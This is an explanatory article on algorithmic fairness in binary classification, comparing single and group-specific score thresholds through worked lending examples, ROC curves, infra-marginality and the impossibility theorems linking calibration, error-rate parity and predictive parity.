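# Group-specific thresholds and a single threshold in binary classification: parity, accuracy and law

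## What are a score, a threshold and a measure of group fairness?

A binary classifier is a rule that sorts people into two classes, as when a bank accepts some loan applicants and rejects the rest. Most such classifiers work in two steps. In the bank's case, a statistical model gives each applicant a score, a number meant to rise with the chance that the applicant will repay. The bank then lends to everyone whose score is above a cutoff, called the threshold. If scores are distributed differently in two groups of applicants, such as two ethnic groups, a bank that applies a single threshold will usually lend to a larger share of one group and will often reject a larger share of the other group's reliable borrowers. Setting a separate threshold for each group can close many of these gaps, but the bank would generally lend less accurately and would require a higher score from some applicants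 than from others.

Whether the bank should do that depends partly on which gap one wants to close. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) write in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, that researchers have proposed dozens of statistical criteria of fairness. Similar criteria already appeared in arguments over educational tests in the 1960s and 1970s. The four criteria that matter most for choosing thresholds all compare simple proportions, and most of the confusion about them comes from losing track of the denominators.

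### Scores and calibration

Y is 1 if an applicant would repay and 0 if not. The bank does not know Y when it decides, but it knows some facts about the applicant, such as income and past debts. Among all the applicants who share those facts, some fraction would repay. That fraction is the true probability of repayment given what the bank knows, and the score is meant to estimate it. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) point out in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that a score may be only loosely related to the true probability and may not lie between 0 and 1. For example, COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to judge the risk that a defendant will reoffend, gives scores from 1 to 10.

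Y must also be defined, and the definition greatly affects the default rate. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) studied American credit scores from 2003 and counted people as defaulters if they fell at least 90 days behind on at least one account within the next 18 to 24 months. A score of 620, a common cutoff for prime-rate loans, corresponds to an 18% default rate by that definition, but the chance of default on an individual new loan is about 2%.

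A score is calibrated within groups if the bank can take it at face value in each group. Among people with a score of 0.6, 60% repay in group A and 60% repay in group B, and likewise at every other score. In symbols, with R for the score and G for the group, the condition is that for every score r and every group g

P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = g) = r.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, explain why one would want calibration. Without it, the same score would mean different chances of the outcome in the two groups, and a decision maker would have a clear incentive to treat people with equal scores differently. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, requires only that the two groups have the same outcome rate at each score, whatever that rate is. This condition is slightly weaker, but the two are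 nearly equivalent because one can always relabel the scores to match the rates.

Calibration is a fairly weak requirement, though. It concerns the repayment rate among people with the same score, and the bank still can't tell which six in ten of the applicants with a score of 0.6 will repay. A bank that knew only its applicants' group could score each one at their group's average repayment rate, and those scores would also be calibrated within groups.

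In an invented example, two groups of 1,000 people each apply for a loan. The scores take only four values and are perfectly calibrated in both groups, so the number of people who would repay at each score is the score times the number of applicants with that score.

| Score | Applicants in A | Would repay | Applicants in B | Would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 200 | 40 | 400 | 80 |
| 0.4 | 200 | 80 | 300 | 120 |
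| 0.6 | 300 | 180 | 200 | 120 |
| 0.8 | 300 | 240 | 100 | 80 |
| All | 1,000 | 540 | 1,000 | 400 |

A group's base rate is the share of its members for whom the outcome is true. Here it is 54% in group A and 40% in group B.

### Where the threshold comes from

The bank still has to put its cutoff somewhere, and the costs of its mistakes determine where. Suppose that accepting an applicant yields Y − c and turning one down yields nothing, where c is a number between 0 and 1. A borrower who repays then brings in 1 − c, and one who does not costs the bank c. If an applicant will repay with probability p, the expected yield from accepting is

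p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(−c) = p − c,

which is positive exactly when p is greater than c. The bank does best by accepting everyone whose probability of repayment exceeds c and nobody whose probability falls short of it. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, give this argument for a different decision, whether to detain a defendant before trial. There the benefit is a violent crime prevented and c is the cost of detaining someone, measured in crimes.

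A calibrated score equals p, so the best threshold is c. If the score is calibrated in both groups and a loan is worth the same to the bank whoever takes it out, the most profitable rule based on the score is a single threshold, c, for both groups.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues call their quantity "immediate utility" because it ignores the long-term effects of a decision rule. They also assume that every crime does equal harm and every detention costs the same. The set-up further assumes that the decision does not change the outcome, which Barocas and colleagues say is often untrue in reality. For example, a college that flags a student as likely to drop out may then help the student to stay.

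Suppose a bank gains g on a good loan and loses l on a bad one. Accepting an applicant is profitable on average when pg is greater than (1 − p)l, so the threshold is c = l/(g + l). Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt's *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, an interactive companion to the paper by Hardt, Price and Srebro, uses the example of a bank that makes $300 on a repaid loan and loses $700 on a default, which gives a threshold of 0.7. Barocas and colleagues suppose that a bad loan costs six times what a good one earns, which gives a threshold of 6/7, or about 0.86. The lender in the study by Hardt and colleagues breaks even where 82% of people do not default.

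Plain accuracy, the share of decisions that are right, is the case c = 0.5. Accepting an applicant is right with probability p and rejecting them is right with probability 1 − p, so accepting is more likely to be right when p is above 0.5. A bank that maximises accuracy treats a bad loan and a missed good loan as equally serious, which few lenders would do. In the invented population, a cutoff of 0.5 gets 1,400 of the 2,000 decisions right, but the bank loses $10,000 if it gains $300 from each success and loses $700 on each failure. Raising the cutoff to 0.7 earns the bank $40,000, although only 1,300 decisions are then right. So when a fairness constraint lowers accuracy, the resulting loss of money or increase in crime may be larger or smaller than the drop in accuracy suggests.

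### Four outcomes and the rates built from them

Every lending decision has one of four outcomes. The bank may lend to someone who repays (a true positive) or to someone who does not (a false positive). It may turn away someone who would have repaid (a false negative) or someone who would not have (a true negative). The rates below are all calculated from the counts of these four outcomes. At a cutoff of 0.5, the bank accepts everyone who scores 0.6 or 0.8, which gives the following results.

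| Result at a cutoff of 0.5 | How to work it out | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | accepted, would repay | 420 | 200 |
| False positives | accepted, would not repay | 180 | 100 |
| False negatives | turned down, would repay | 120 | 200 |
| True negatives | turned down, would not repay | 280 | 500 |
| Acceptance rate | accepted ÷ all applicants | 60% | 30% |
| True positive rate (TPR) | true positives ÷ all who would repay | 77.8% | 50% |
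| False positive rate (FPR) | false positives ÷ all who would not repay | 39.1% | 16.7% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | true positives ÷ all accepted | 70% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy | right decisions ÷ all applicants | 70% | 70% |

The true positive rate and the positive predictive value are easy to mix up because both have the same numerator, the accepted applicants who repay. In group A, the true positive rate is 420 out of the 540 applicants who would repay, and the positive predictive value is 420 out of the 600 who are accepted. The first is a reliable borrower's chance of getting a loan, while the second is the share of the bank's loans that will be repaid, which matters to its shareholders.

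These rates cannot move independently of one another. Chouldechova gives an identity that ties them to the base rate, here written p for the group as a whole:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

For group B that is 0.4/0.6 × 0.333/0.667 × 0.5, or 16.7%, which matches the table.

The word "positive" also causes confusion. In lending, it is natural to call repayment the positive outcome, and acceptance is then a benefit. In the COMPAS literature, the positive outcome is reoffending, and a false positive is a person whom the tool labels high risk but who would not have reoffended. A high false positive rate there gives the affected group grounds for complaint, whereas in the table it means that more of group A's bad risks received loans. The labels can be reversed even within lending, because models that predict default commonly call default the positive class, as Barocas and colleagues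 note.

### Four measures of parity

Here, a measure of group fairness requires one or more of these rates to be equal across groups. D = 1 means that the bank accepts an applicant.

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires equal acceptance rates:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B).

Demographic parity requires the bank to lend to the same share of each group. At the 0.5 cutoff, it lends to 60% of one group and 30% of the other. The condition does not depend on Y, and Hardt and colleagues object to this for two reasons. First, a bank could satisfy the condition by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the percentages match. Second, the condition rules out the perfect classifier whenever base rates differ. A bank that lent to exactly the people who would repay would accept 54% of group A and 40% of group B, which violates demographic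 parity.

Their own proposal, equal opportunity, looks only at the people who would repay and requires equal true positive rates:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B).

A reliable borrower should have the same chance of a loan in either group. In the example, 77.8% of group A's reliable borrowers get one and half of group B's do. Hardt and colleagues also define a stricter condition, equalized odds, which adds equal false positive rates:

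P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 0 and for y = 1.

People who would not repay must also have the same chance of a loan in each group. The bank does not meet this requirement, since its false positive rates are 39.1% and 16.7%. The perfect classifier meets both requirements because its true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate is zero in every group, whatever the base rates.

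Predictive parity turns the conditional probability around and requires equal positive predictive values:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B).

Predictive parity requires that, among the people the bank accepts, the same share repays in each group. The bank narrowly fails this test, since 70% of the people it accepts from group A repay, compared with 66.7% from group B. The scores are calibrated, and every one is exactly right in both groups, but the bank's decision treats 0.6 and 0.8 alike as "accept". Half of the people it accepts from group A scored 0.8, compared with only a third from group B. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (Benger and Ligett, 2026) stresses that even the true probabilities generally violate predictive parity once someone applies a single threshold to them.

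The name of this measure is used less consistently than the names of the other three. Benger and Ligett reserve it for decisions that also equalise the false omission rate, the share of rejected applicants who would have repaid (30% in group A and 28.6% in group B). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* applies it to scores, requiring that people with the same score have the same likelihood of the outcome, which is close to what most statisticians call calibration. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives "PPV parity" as an alternative, which would avoid the ambiguity but has not replaced the older name.

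Another measure is equal accuracy, which the bank meets because it gets 70% of its decisions right in each group. It makes 300 mistakes in each group, but most of those in group A (180) are loans to people who will not repay, while most of those in group B (200) are refusals to people who would have repaid.

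## Why does a single threshold give groups unequal results?

The bank's scores take four values, so a single cutoff can go in only five places. The table gives the results for each, with group A first.

| Who gets a loan | Acceptance rate | TPR | FPR | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | undefined |
| Scores of 0.8 | 30% / 10% | 44.4% / 20% | 13.0% / 3.3% | 80% / 80% |
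| Scores of 0.6 and above | 60% / 30% | 77.8% / 50% | 39.1% / 16.7% | 70% / 66.7% |
| Scores of 0.4 and above | 80% / 60% | 92.6% / 80% | 65.2% / 46.7% | 62.5% / 53.3% |
| Everyone | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 54% / 40% |

Moving the cutoff changes the size of the gaps in the acceptance rate, TPR and FPR, but they close only when the bank lends to everyone or to nobody, and neither policy requires a score. The positive predictive values match at a cutoff of 0.8 because everyone who gets a loan at that cutoff has the same score. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) examines the full range of thresholds for a calibrated score in two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%, and the gap in error rates persists throughout.

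With a calibrated score, the cutoff and the number of people in each group at each score determine every figure in the table. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that a group's PPV is the average score of its members above the cutoff. Its TPR is the sum of those members' scores divided by the sum of all its members' scores. Group A has more people at the high scores, so more of its members clear any cutoff.

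Reliable borrowers also fare differently depending on their group, even though they are all equally good customers, because the bank can see only their scores, not whether they are reliable. In group B, 20% of reliable borrowers have a score of 0.2, compared with 7% in group A.

### Equal base rates are not enough

The average of a calibrated score over a group is the group's base rate, so two groups with different base rates must have different score distributions. Distributions can also differ when the base rates are the same. Suppose groups C and D have 1,000 people each and half of each group would repay. In group C, half the people score 0.4 and half score 0.6. In group D, half score 0.2 and half score 0.8.

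With a cutoff of 0.7, the bank lends to nobody in group C and half of group D. With a cutoff of 0.3, it lends to everyone in group C and still only half of group D, so group C now has the advantage. A cutoff of 0.5 gives demographic parity because the bank accepts half of each group, but it lends to 80% of the reliable borrowers in group D and only 60% of those in group C.

The bank's data are more informative about one group than about the other. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that the true probabilities lie closer to 0 and 1 when the data are informative, and cluster around the group's average when they are not. A group the bank knows little about therefore does badly under a high cutoff and well under a low one.

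This also means that a high false positive rate does not necessarily indicate poor information. Corbett-Davies and Goel tested this with data from Broward County, Florida, where Black defendants had a higher false positive rate than white defendants. They made the predictions for Black defendants less accurate by merging low-risk and high-risk people and giving them all their average score. The false positive rate fell, but it matched the white rate only when the scores were barely better than random. At that point, a Black defendant who reoffended had a 57% chance of scoring higher than one who did not, compared with 50% for random guessing.

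*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves a more general result that also covers groups with equal base rates. If the data on two groups have different distributions, then whichever finite list of parity criteria a classifier satisfies, it will violate another criterion.

### Infra-marginality

Economists ran into this problem decades earlier, when they tested human decision makers for discrimination. Gary Becker proposed the outcome test. He argued that if a bank holds everyone to the same standard, its minority borrowers should repay as often as its white borrowers. If they repay more often, the bank has probably been lending only to exceptionally good minority applicants. Researchers later applied the test to the police by comparing how often searches of drivers of different races turned up contraband.

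The outcome test compares averages over everyone above the threshold, but this kind of discrimination concerns where the threshold lies. The people just at the threshold are the marginal cases, and the averages mostly reflect people well above it. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. According to *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016), the first detailed discussion of it was in *Outcome Tests of Racial Disparities in Police Practices* (Ayres, 2002).

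In an example from Simoiu and colleagues, white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers search anyone whose chance is at least 10%. They find contraband in 75% of their searches of white drivers but only 50% of their searches of Black drivers, which looks like bias against Black drivers even though the threshold is the same for everyone.

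The rates can even suggest discrimination against the wrong group. In another of their examples, officers search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches, respectively. Both comparisons suggest discrimination against red drivers. These figures could arise if officers searched red drivers above a 30% risk and blue drivers above 35%. But if the blue drivers' risks were more spread out, the same figures could arise with a lower threshold for blue drivers, 25% compared with 30% for red drivers.

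Equal rates can also be misleading. *What Constitutes Evidence of Discrimination in Lending?* (Ferguson and Peters, 1995) shows that in a simple model where minority applicants are less creditworthy on average, equal denial rates or equal default rates always imply that the bank is discriminating. This result depends on the model, since a single cutoff of 0.8 produces equal default rates of 20% in the example with groups A and B.

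According to Simoiu and colleagues, Knowles and colleagues defended the outcome test in 2001 by arguing that drivers and police respond to one another until the success rate of searches equals the search threshold, in which case the test works. Critics replied that the argument assumes every driver knows exactly how likely the police are to search them. Simoiu and colleagues instead used 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina to estimate the thresholds and the risk distributions together. They found that infra-marginality can make the outcome test misleading in practice.

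*A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) combines the outcome test with a comparison of how often each group is searched. If one group becomes steadily more common relative to the other as risk rises, at least one of the two tests must be right, so an analyst can trust their shared result when they agree. The red and blue drivers don't meet this condition because the blue drivers' risks are much more spread out.

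For classifiers too, unequal error rates neither show that thresholds were unequal nor rule it out. Corbett-Davies and Goel explain that a group's false positive rate may be higher because the group faces a lower threshold for detention or because it has a higher base rate. They also imagine that prosecutors begin to charge more Black people with minor drug offences, and that courts release all of these defendants before trial because they are unlikely to commit a violent crime. The false positive rate for Black defendants would fall because its denominator would grow, even though the policy had arguably harmed Black people and had not helped anyone already detained.

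### What no rule can equalise at once

Some inequalities would remain under any decision rule, including one with separate thresholds. This follows from Chouldechova's identity, FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR. The identity comes from equating two expressions for the ratio of bad loans to good ones, ((1 − p) × FPR)/(p × TPR) and (1 − PPV)/PPV.

If two groups have the same PPV and TPR, the only term on the right side of the equation that differs between them is p/(1 − p), the odds of repayment. With base rates of 54% for group A and 40% for group B, group A's FPR would have to be 1.76 times group B's. Chouldechova used this reasoning to explain COMPAS's unequal error rates. Its PPVs were about equal for Black and white defendants, but 51% of the Black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39% of the white defendants.

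Matsui Smola and Smola show that there are only two exceptions, both degenerate. Either the bank makes no good loans, so the TPR is zero, or it makes no bad ones, so the PPV is 100% and the FPR is zero. In the second case, the bank can still reject many good borrowers, as long as it rejects the same share of them in each group. This condition is slightly weaker than perfect prediction, which is how people often describe the exception.

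Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related theorem about scores. A score can be calibrated within each group and also have the same average in both groups, among people with the outcome and among people without it, only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. In the example, people who would repay have an average score of 0.63 in group A and 0.50 in group B, and people who would not repay average 0.43 in group A and 0.33 in group B.

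The proof is short. Let y be the average score of people who would repay and x the average score of people who would not. Calibration means that a group's scores add up to the number of its members who would repay, so (1 − p)x + py = p. For groups A and B that gives

0.46x + 0.54y = 0.54

0.60x + 0.40y = 0.40.

Suppose x, the average score of people who would not repay, is the same in both groups, and so is y, the average score of people who would. If the base rates differ, the only solution to both equations is x = 0 and y = 1, so everyone who would repay must score 1 and everyone else must score 0. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are identical and other solutions exist. The averages can still differ between groups, as they do in groups C and D, where people who would repay average 0.52 and 0.68 respectively.

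Demographic parity and equalized odds conflict too. A group's acceptance rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, or FPR + p(TPR − FPR), where p is the group's base rate. If two groups have the same TPR and FPR but different base rates, their acceptance rates match only when TPR equals FPR, as *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) also finds. The bank would then accept applicants who would repay and applicants who would default at the same rate.

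### Small gaps instead of none

These theorems all concern exact equality. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022) argue that practitioners are usually content with approximate equality, and that many models become possible if gaps of, say, five percentage points are acceptable. They tested this on five real datasets, including Ukrainian school exams and Taiwanese loans, which gave them 32 combinations of an outcome and a way of dividing people into groups. For each combination, they looked for a list of people to select in which 30% were false positives and the gaps in TPR, FPR and PPV stayed within the tolerance. In 29 of the 32 cases, they found such a list for at least one list length.

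Whether a list was feasible depended on the base rates. No list was feasible for rural and urban students taking a German exam, whose base rates were 27% and 9%. In American data on travel times, the base rates of racial groups differed by up to 21 points but were closer to 50%. Lists covering anywhere from 5% to 55% of the people were feasible there.

*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites these experiments as a sign that the impossibility theorems often overstate the trade-offs in practice.

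The experiments show only that suitable lists exist. Building them requires knowing who really has the outcome, which a bank does not know when it decides. Bell and colleagues leave open how to find a model that would select the right people.

A five-point tolerance is also easy to meet when the bank accepts very few people, because TPR and FPR are then close to zero in every group. Suppose the bank can afford only 80 loans and draws lots among the 400 people who score 0.8. On average, 60 loans go to group A and 20 to group B. The TPRs are 8.9% and 4%, the FPRs are 2.6% and 0.7%, and the PPV is 80% in both groups, so every gap is within five points. Yet members of group A are three times as likely as members of group B to get a loan, and reliable borrowers in group A are more than twice as likely to get one as those in group B. *When fairness metrics fail* (2024) similarly argues in general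 terms that a rule can satisfy a parity criterion to within a small tolerance and still be maximally unfair in the utility it gives each group.

The room for compromise is easier to calculate for calibrated scores. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that a score can nearly meet their three conditions only if it predicts almost perfectly or the groups have almost equal base rates, and an equation in Matsui Smola and Smola's appendix can be used to calculate how close to either the score must come. The equation uses the difference, within one group, between the average score of people who would repay and that of people who would not. One minus this difference, multiplied by the gap in base rates, equals a weighted average of two gaps between the groups' average scores, one among people who would repay and the other among people who would not. In group A the difference is 0.19, and the gaps between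 the groups are 13 and 10 points. To bring both gaps down to five points without changing the base rates, the bank would need a far more accurate score, with a difference of at least 0.64.

For decisions, Matsui Smola and Smola show that the gap in acceptance rates plus the larger of the gaps in TPR and FPR must be at least the gap in base rates multiplied by TPR − FPR. In the example, this lower bound is 5.4 points at a cutoff of 0.5. The bank's gaps are far above it, at 30 points in acceptance rate and 27.8 points in TPR.

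## How do separate thresholds make results equal, and which results can they not equalise?

A bank that sets a separate cutoff for each group can usually equalise one measure of its choice across groups. It does not need to retrain its model, because it changes only how it turns scores into decisions, which researchers call post-processing. To decide on an applicant, the bank needs only their score and group. But to choose the cutoffs for most measures, it must first know how scores relate to repayment in each group, as Hardt and colleagues point out. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes post-processing as a standard tool for equalising error rates.

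The table gives a most accurate rule for each measure in the example with groups A and B. Group A's figures come first.

| Measure | Who gets a loan in A | Who gets a loan in B | Acceptance rate | TPR | FPR | PPV | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (single cutoff of 0.5) | 0.6 and above | 0.6 and above | 60% / 30% | 77.8% / 50% | 39.1% / 16.7% | 70% / 66.7% | 70% |
| Demographic parity | 0.8 only | 0.6 and above | 30% / 30% | 44.4% / 50% | 13.0% / 16.7% | 80% / 66.7% | 67% |
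| Equal opportunity | 0.8, and 50 of the 300 at 0.6 | 0.6 and above | 35% / 30% | 50% / 50% | 17.4% / 16.7% | 77.1% / 66.7% | 67.5% |
| Equalized odds | 0.8, and 80 of the 300 at 0.6 | 0.6 and above, and about 33 of the 300 at 0.4 | 38% / 33.3% | 53.3% / 53.3% | 20% / 20% | 75.8% / 64% | 67.47% |
| Predictive parity | 0.6 and above, and 75 of the 200 at 0.4 | 0.6 and above | 67.5% / 30% | 83.3% / 50% | 48.9% / 16.7% | 66.7% / 66.7% | 69.25% |

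### Demographic parity

To lend to the same share q of each group, the bank ranks the applicants within each group and accepts the top q. In other words, it cuts both groups at the same quantile, choosing a threshold t for each group g such that

P(R > t | G = g) = q.

This requires only the scores. The bank could do it without knowing whether anyone had ever repaid.

In the example, the bank can lend to 30% of each group by raising group A's cutoff to 0.7 and leaving group B's at 0.5, or to 60% of each by leaving group A's at 0.5 and lowering group B's to 0.3. Both policies get 1,340 of the 2,000 decisions right, or 67%, compared with 70% for the single cutoff. Any common lending rate between 30% and 60% also gives 67%. Each extra percentage point adds ten loans to people in group A who score 0.6, of whom six repay, and ten to people in group B who score 0.4, of whom four repay. The total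 stays the same because the bank gains two right decisions in group A and loses two in group B.

The bank therefore cannot use accuracy to choose between the two policies, although they affect people very differently. If it approves 30% of each group, 300 people in group A lose their loans and nobody in group B gains one, which critics call levelling down. If it approves 60% of each group, 300 more people in group B get loans, of whom 120 repay and 180 default.

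The exact tie comes from the example's round numbers. If group A were twice as large, the bank would lose twice as many right decisions by moving group A's cutoff, and it would do better to move group B's. In general, a bank that wants to limit its losses has a reason to move the smaller group's cutoff more than the larger group's.

Demographic parity also changes the other rates. When both groups have a selection rate of 30%, the gap in TPR shrinks from 27.8 points to 5.6, and group B now has the higher rate, while the gap in PPV grows from 3.3 points to 13.3.

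### Equal opportunity and the ROC curve

Equal opportunity is easiest to see on a graph. A group's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows its FPR on the horizontal axis and its TPR on the vertical axis, with one point for each possible threshold. The curve starts at the bottom left, where the bank lends to nobody, and rises to the top right, where it lends to everybody. A useless score gives a diagonal line, and a better score gives a curve that bulges further towards the top left, where the bank would accept every good borrower and no bad ones.

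Group A's curve passes through the points (13.0%, 44.4%), (39.1%, 77.8%) and (65.2%, 92.6%). Group B's passes through (3.3%, 20%), (16.7%, 50%) and (46.7%, 80%). For equal opportunity, the bank picks one height on the graph and moves each group along its own curve until it reaches that height. (Equal false positive rates work the same way, with a vertical line in place of a horizontal one.)

The scores in the example take only four values, so each curve has corners joined by straight lines. To reach a point between two corners, the bank must draw lots among people with the same score. Hardt and colleagues show that when the curves are continuous, one fixed threshold for each group is enough without a lottery.

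Starting from the cutoff of 0.5, the bank can equalise the TPRs by lowering group A's to 50% or raising group B's to 77.8%. Lowering group A's means refusing 250 of the 300 people who score 0.6, which results in 50 fewer correct decisions. Raising group B's means accepting about 278 of the 300 people who score 0.4, which results in about 56 fewer. The most accurate rule with equal TPRs therefore lends to 350 people in group A instead of 600 and changes nothing for group B.

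That result depends on counting both kinds of mistake equally. The earlier lender that gains $300 on a good loan and loses $700 on a bad one earns $40,000 at its best single cutoff, with TPRs of 44.4% for group A and 20% for group B. Raising group B's TPR to 44.4% reduces the lender's profit to about $23,700, and lowering group A's to 20% reduces it to $23,500, so the lender now does better by lending to more people in group B. Equalising TPRs can therefore mean fewer loans for one group or more for the other, and in both examples the better option for the lender is only slightly better.

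### Equalized odds

Equalized odds requires both groups to have the same TPR and the same FPR, which means the same point on the ROC graph. With one threshold per group, this is possible only where the groups' ROC curves meet.

The ROC curves for groups A and B happen to cross at an FPR of 20% and a TPR of 53.3%. To reach that point in group A, the bank accepts everyone who scores 0.8 and 80 of the 300 people who score 0.6. It then makes 288 of the 540 possible good loans and 92 of the 460 possible bad ones. In group B, it accepts everyone who scores 0.6 or above and about 33 of the 300 people who score 0.4. This rule gets 67.47% of decisions right, so also requiring equal false positive rates adds less than one wrong decision in 2,000.

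The curves often meet only at the two ends, where the bank lends to nobody or to everybody. With three or more groups, any other point common to all the curves would be a coincidence. In the earlier example, group C has scores of 0.4 and 0.6, and group D has scores of 0.2 and 0.8. With a cutoff of 0.5, group C is at (40%, 60%) and group D is at (20%, 80%). Group D's curve lies above group C's everywhere between the ends, so no pair of thresholds gives equalized odds unless the bank lends to nobody or to everybody.

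Hardt and colleagues solve this by choosing thresholds at random. Suppose a group has a low threshold and a high one, and the bank applies the low one with probability p. Everyone above the high threshold gets a loan, nobody below the low one does, and people in between get a loan with probability p. The group's rates are then weighted averages of the rates at the two thresholds:

TPR = p × TPR(low) + (1 − p) × TPR(high)

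FPR = p × FPR(low) + (1 − p) × FPR(high).

On the graph, this puts the group on the straight line between two points of its curve. By varying the thresholds and p, the bank can reach every point in the curve's convex hull, which is the area inside a string pulled tight around the curve. Every group can reach the points where the hulls overlap. The best of these points lies on the upper left edge of the overlap, and the bank finds it by comparing the costs of false positives and false negatives along that edge.

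At each FPR, the edge is only as high as the lowest group's curve, so the group whose repayment the bank predicts worst limits the rates it can achieve for every group. For groups C and D, the most accurate choice is to keep group C at (40%, 60%) and bring group D to the same point, which means refusing a third of the people in group D who score 0.8 and accepting a third of those who score 0.2. The bank's accuracy in group D falls from 80% to 60%, and nobody in group C is better off. Hardt and colleagues count this as an advantage of their criterion, because a bank that loses money by predicting badly for one group has a reason to collect better data on that group. The bank may not be able to get such data, and until it does, more of the reliable borrowers in group D are refused loans.

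The method also works when the bank has only yes-or-no decisions and no scores, but the result is less accurate. With only the decisions from the 0.5 cutoff in groups A and B, the bank could equalise the odds by randomly refusing about 26% of group A's approved applicants and randomly accepting about 15% of group B's rejected ones. Both groups would then have an FPR of 28.8% and a TPR of 57.3%, and overall accuracy would be 64.7%, compared with 67.47% when the bank can use the scores. Accuracy is lower partly because random acceptance is as likely to give a loan to a rejected applicant who would score 0.2 as to one who would score 0.4.

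### The objection to lotteries

The equalized-odds rule for groups A and B decides some loans by lottery, which is hard to defend to an applicant who loses. Someone in group A with a score of 0.6 has a 27% chance of a loan, while someone in group B who is equally likely to repay is certain to get one.

*Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* (Small, Sokol and colleagues, 2024) examines the lottery using the American credit scores that Hardt and colleagues used. White applicants between the two thresholds for their group all have a 50% chance of a loan, even though one with a score of 25 is 6.6 times as likely to default as one with a score of 49.5. Just below the lower threshold, an applicant with a score of 24.5 has no chance, despite being only 1.03 times as likely to default as the one with 25. Black applicants between their own two thresholds have a 97.2% chance, which no white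 applicant can have, and no Black applicant can have a 50% chance. Small and colleagues propose a criterion, equalised individual odds, under which every chance of acceptance open to some members of one group must be open to some members of the others.

Their repair keeps the lottery but makes the chance of a loan rise smoothly from 0 at the low threshold to 1 at the high one. They tried four curves. Depending on the curve, the white applicant with a score of 49.5 became between 2.6 and 5.25 times as likely to get a loan as the one with 25. Accuracy hardly changed, and the gaps in error rates stayed close to zero. They obtained similar results with COMPAS scores for four groups defined by race and sex. Under the fixed lottery, white men with COMPAS scores from 24 to 41 all had an 11.6% chance of being labelled high-risk, although those at the top of the range were almost twice as likely to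 reoffend as those at the bottom.

Smoothing meets the objection that the lottery does not account for risk, but only where the thresholds are far enough apart. For Black applicants in the credit data, the chance of a loan still changed by 9 to 42 percentage points per point of credit score at the steepest part of the curve. People with identical scores can also still get different decisions. Smoothing cannot be applied in groups A and B, because each lottery there involves a single score.

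The bank can also avoid a lottery by accepting a small gap between the groups' rates. If it raises group A's cutoff to 0.7 and keeps group B's at 0.5, the TPRs differ by 5.6 points and the FPRs by 3.6. Accuracy is 67%, about half a point lower than with exact equality. But this works only because the two ROC curves are close together. Groups C and D are 20 points apart on both rates at their most accurate thresholds, and a bank with a small tolerance would still need a lottery to get good results from its scores.

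### Predictive parity

A single cutoff can give unequal PPVs even when the score is calibrated, as the bank's results showed. Canetti, Cohen and colleagues (2019) prove in *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* that for some calibrated scores, the only useful single cutoff that equalises PPV accepts only people with the top score.

Separate cutoffs give the bank more control over each group's PPV. As the bank raises a group's cutoff, the group's PPV rises from the base rate, when everyone gets a loan, to the highest score in the group. Canetti and colleagues show that if both groups have the same set of possible scores, the bank can give them any common PPV between the higher of the two base rates and the top score, provided it can choose at random among applicants at the cutoff. Equalising PPV requires some variation in scores within groups, because a bank that scored all applicants at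 their group's base rate would have a PPV of 54% in group A and 40% in group B, whomever it accepted.

Equalising PPV can, surprisingly, mean accepting more people from the group that already has the higher acceptance rate. In the example, group A has the higher PPV at a cutoff of 0.5, so the most accurate way to equalise PPV is to lend to more of group A's weaker applicants. The bank accepts 75 of the 200 people in group A who score 0.4 and none of the 300 in group B with the same score. Accuracy falls by only 0.75 points, but the gap in acceptance rates widens from 30 points to 37.5. Canetti and colleagues give a similar example, in which the privileged group gets the more lenient cutoff, and say that this "seems blatantly unfair".

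Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022), in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, found the same pattern in COMPAS data. They imagined a court that considers releasing someone who reoffends ten times as bad as detaining someone who would not reoffend. Its best single cutoff is a 15% risk, which gives PPVs of 42% for white defendants and 50% for non-white defendants. To equalise the PPVs with the least harm by this weighting, the court would detain white defendants above a 27% risk and non-white defendants above a 5% risk, which is almost all of them.

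### When the best rule passes over the best applicants

Baumann and colleagues also found that the best rule under predictive parity may not be a threshold in the ordinary sense at all. With a break-even probability of c, the bank's profit from a group is proportional to

number of loans × (PPV − c).

Once the bank has fixed a common PPV above c, it maximises profit by making as many loans as it can at that PPV. If the PPV is above a group's base rate, the bank lends to the people with the highest scores first and works down until the average score falls to the required level. If the PPV is below the base rate, the average is too high even when everyone gets a loan. The bank must then refuse some people to bring the average down, and it refuses the fewest by leaving out those with the highest scores.

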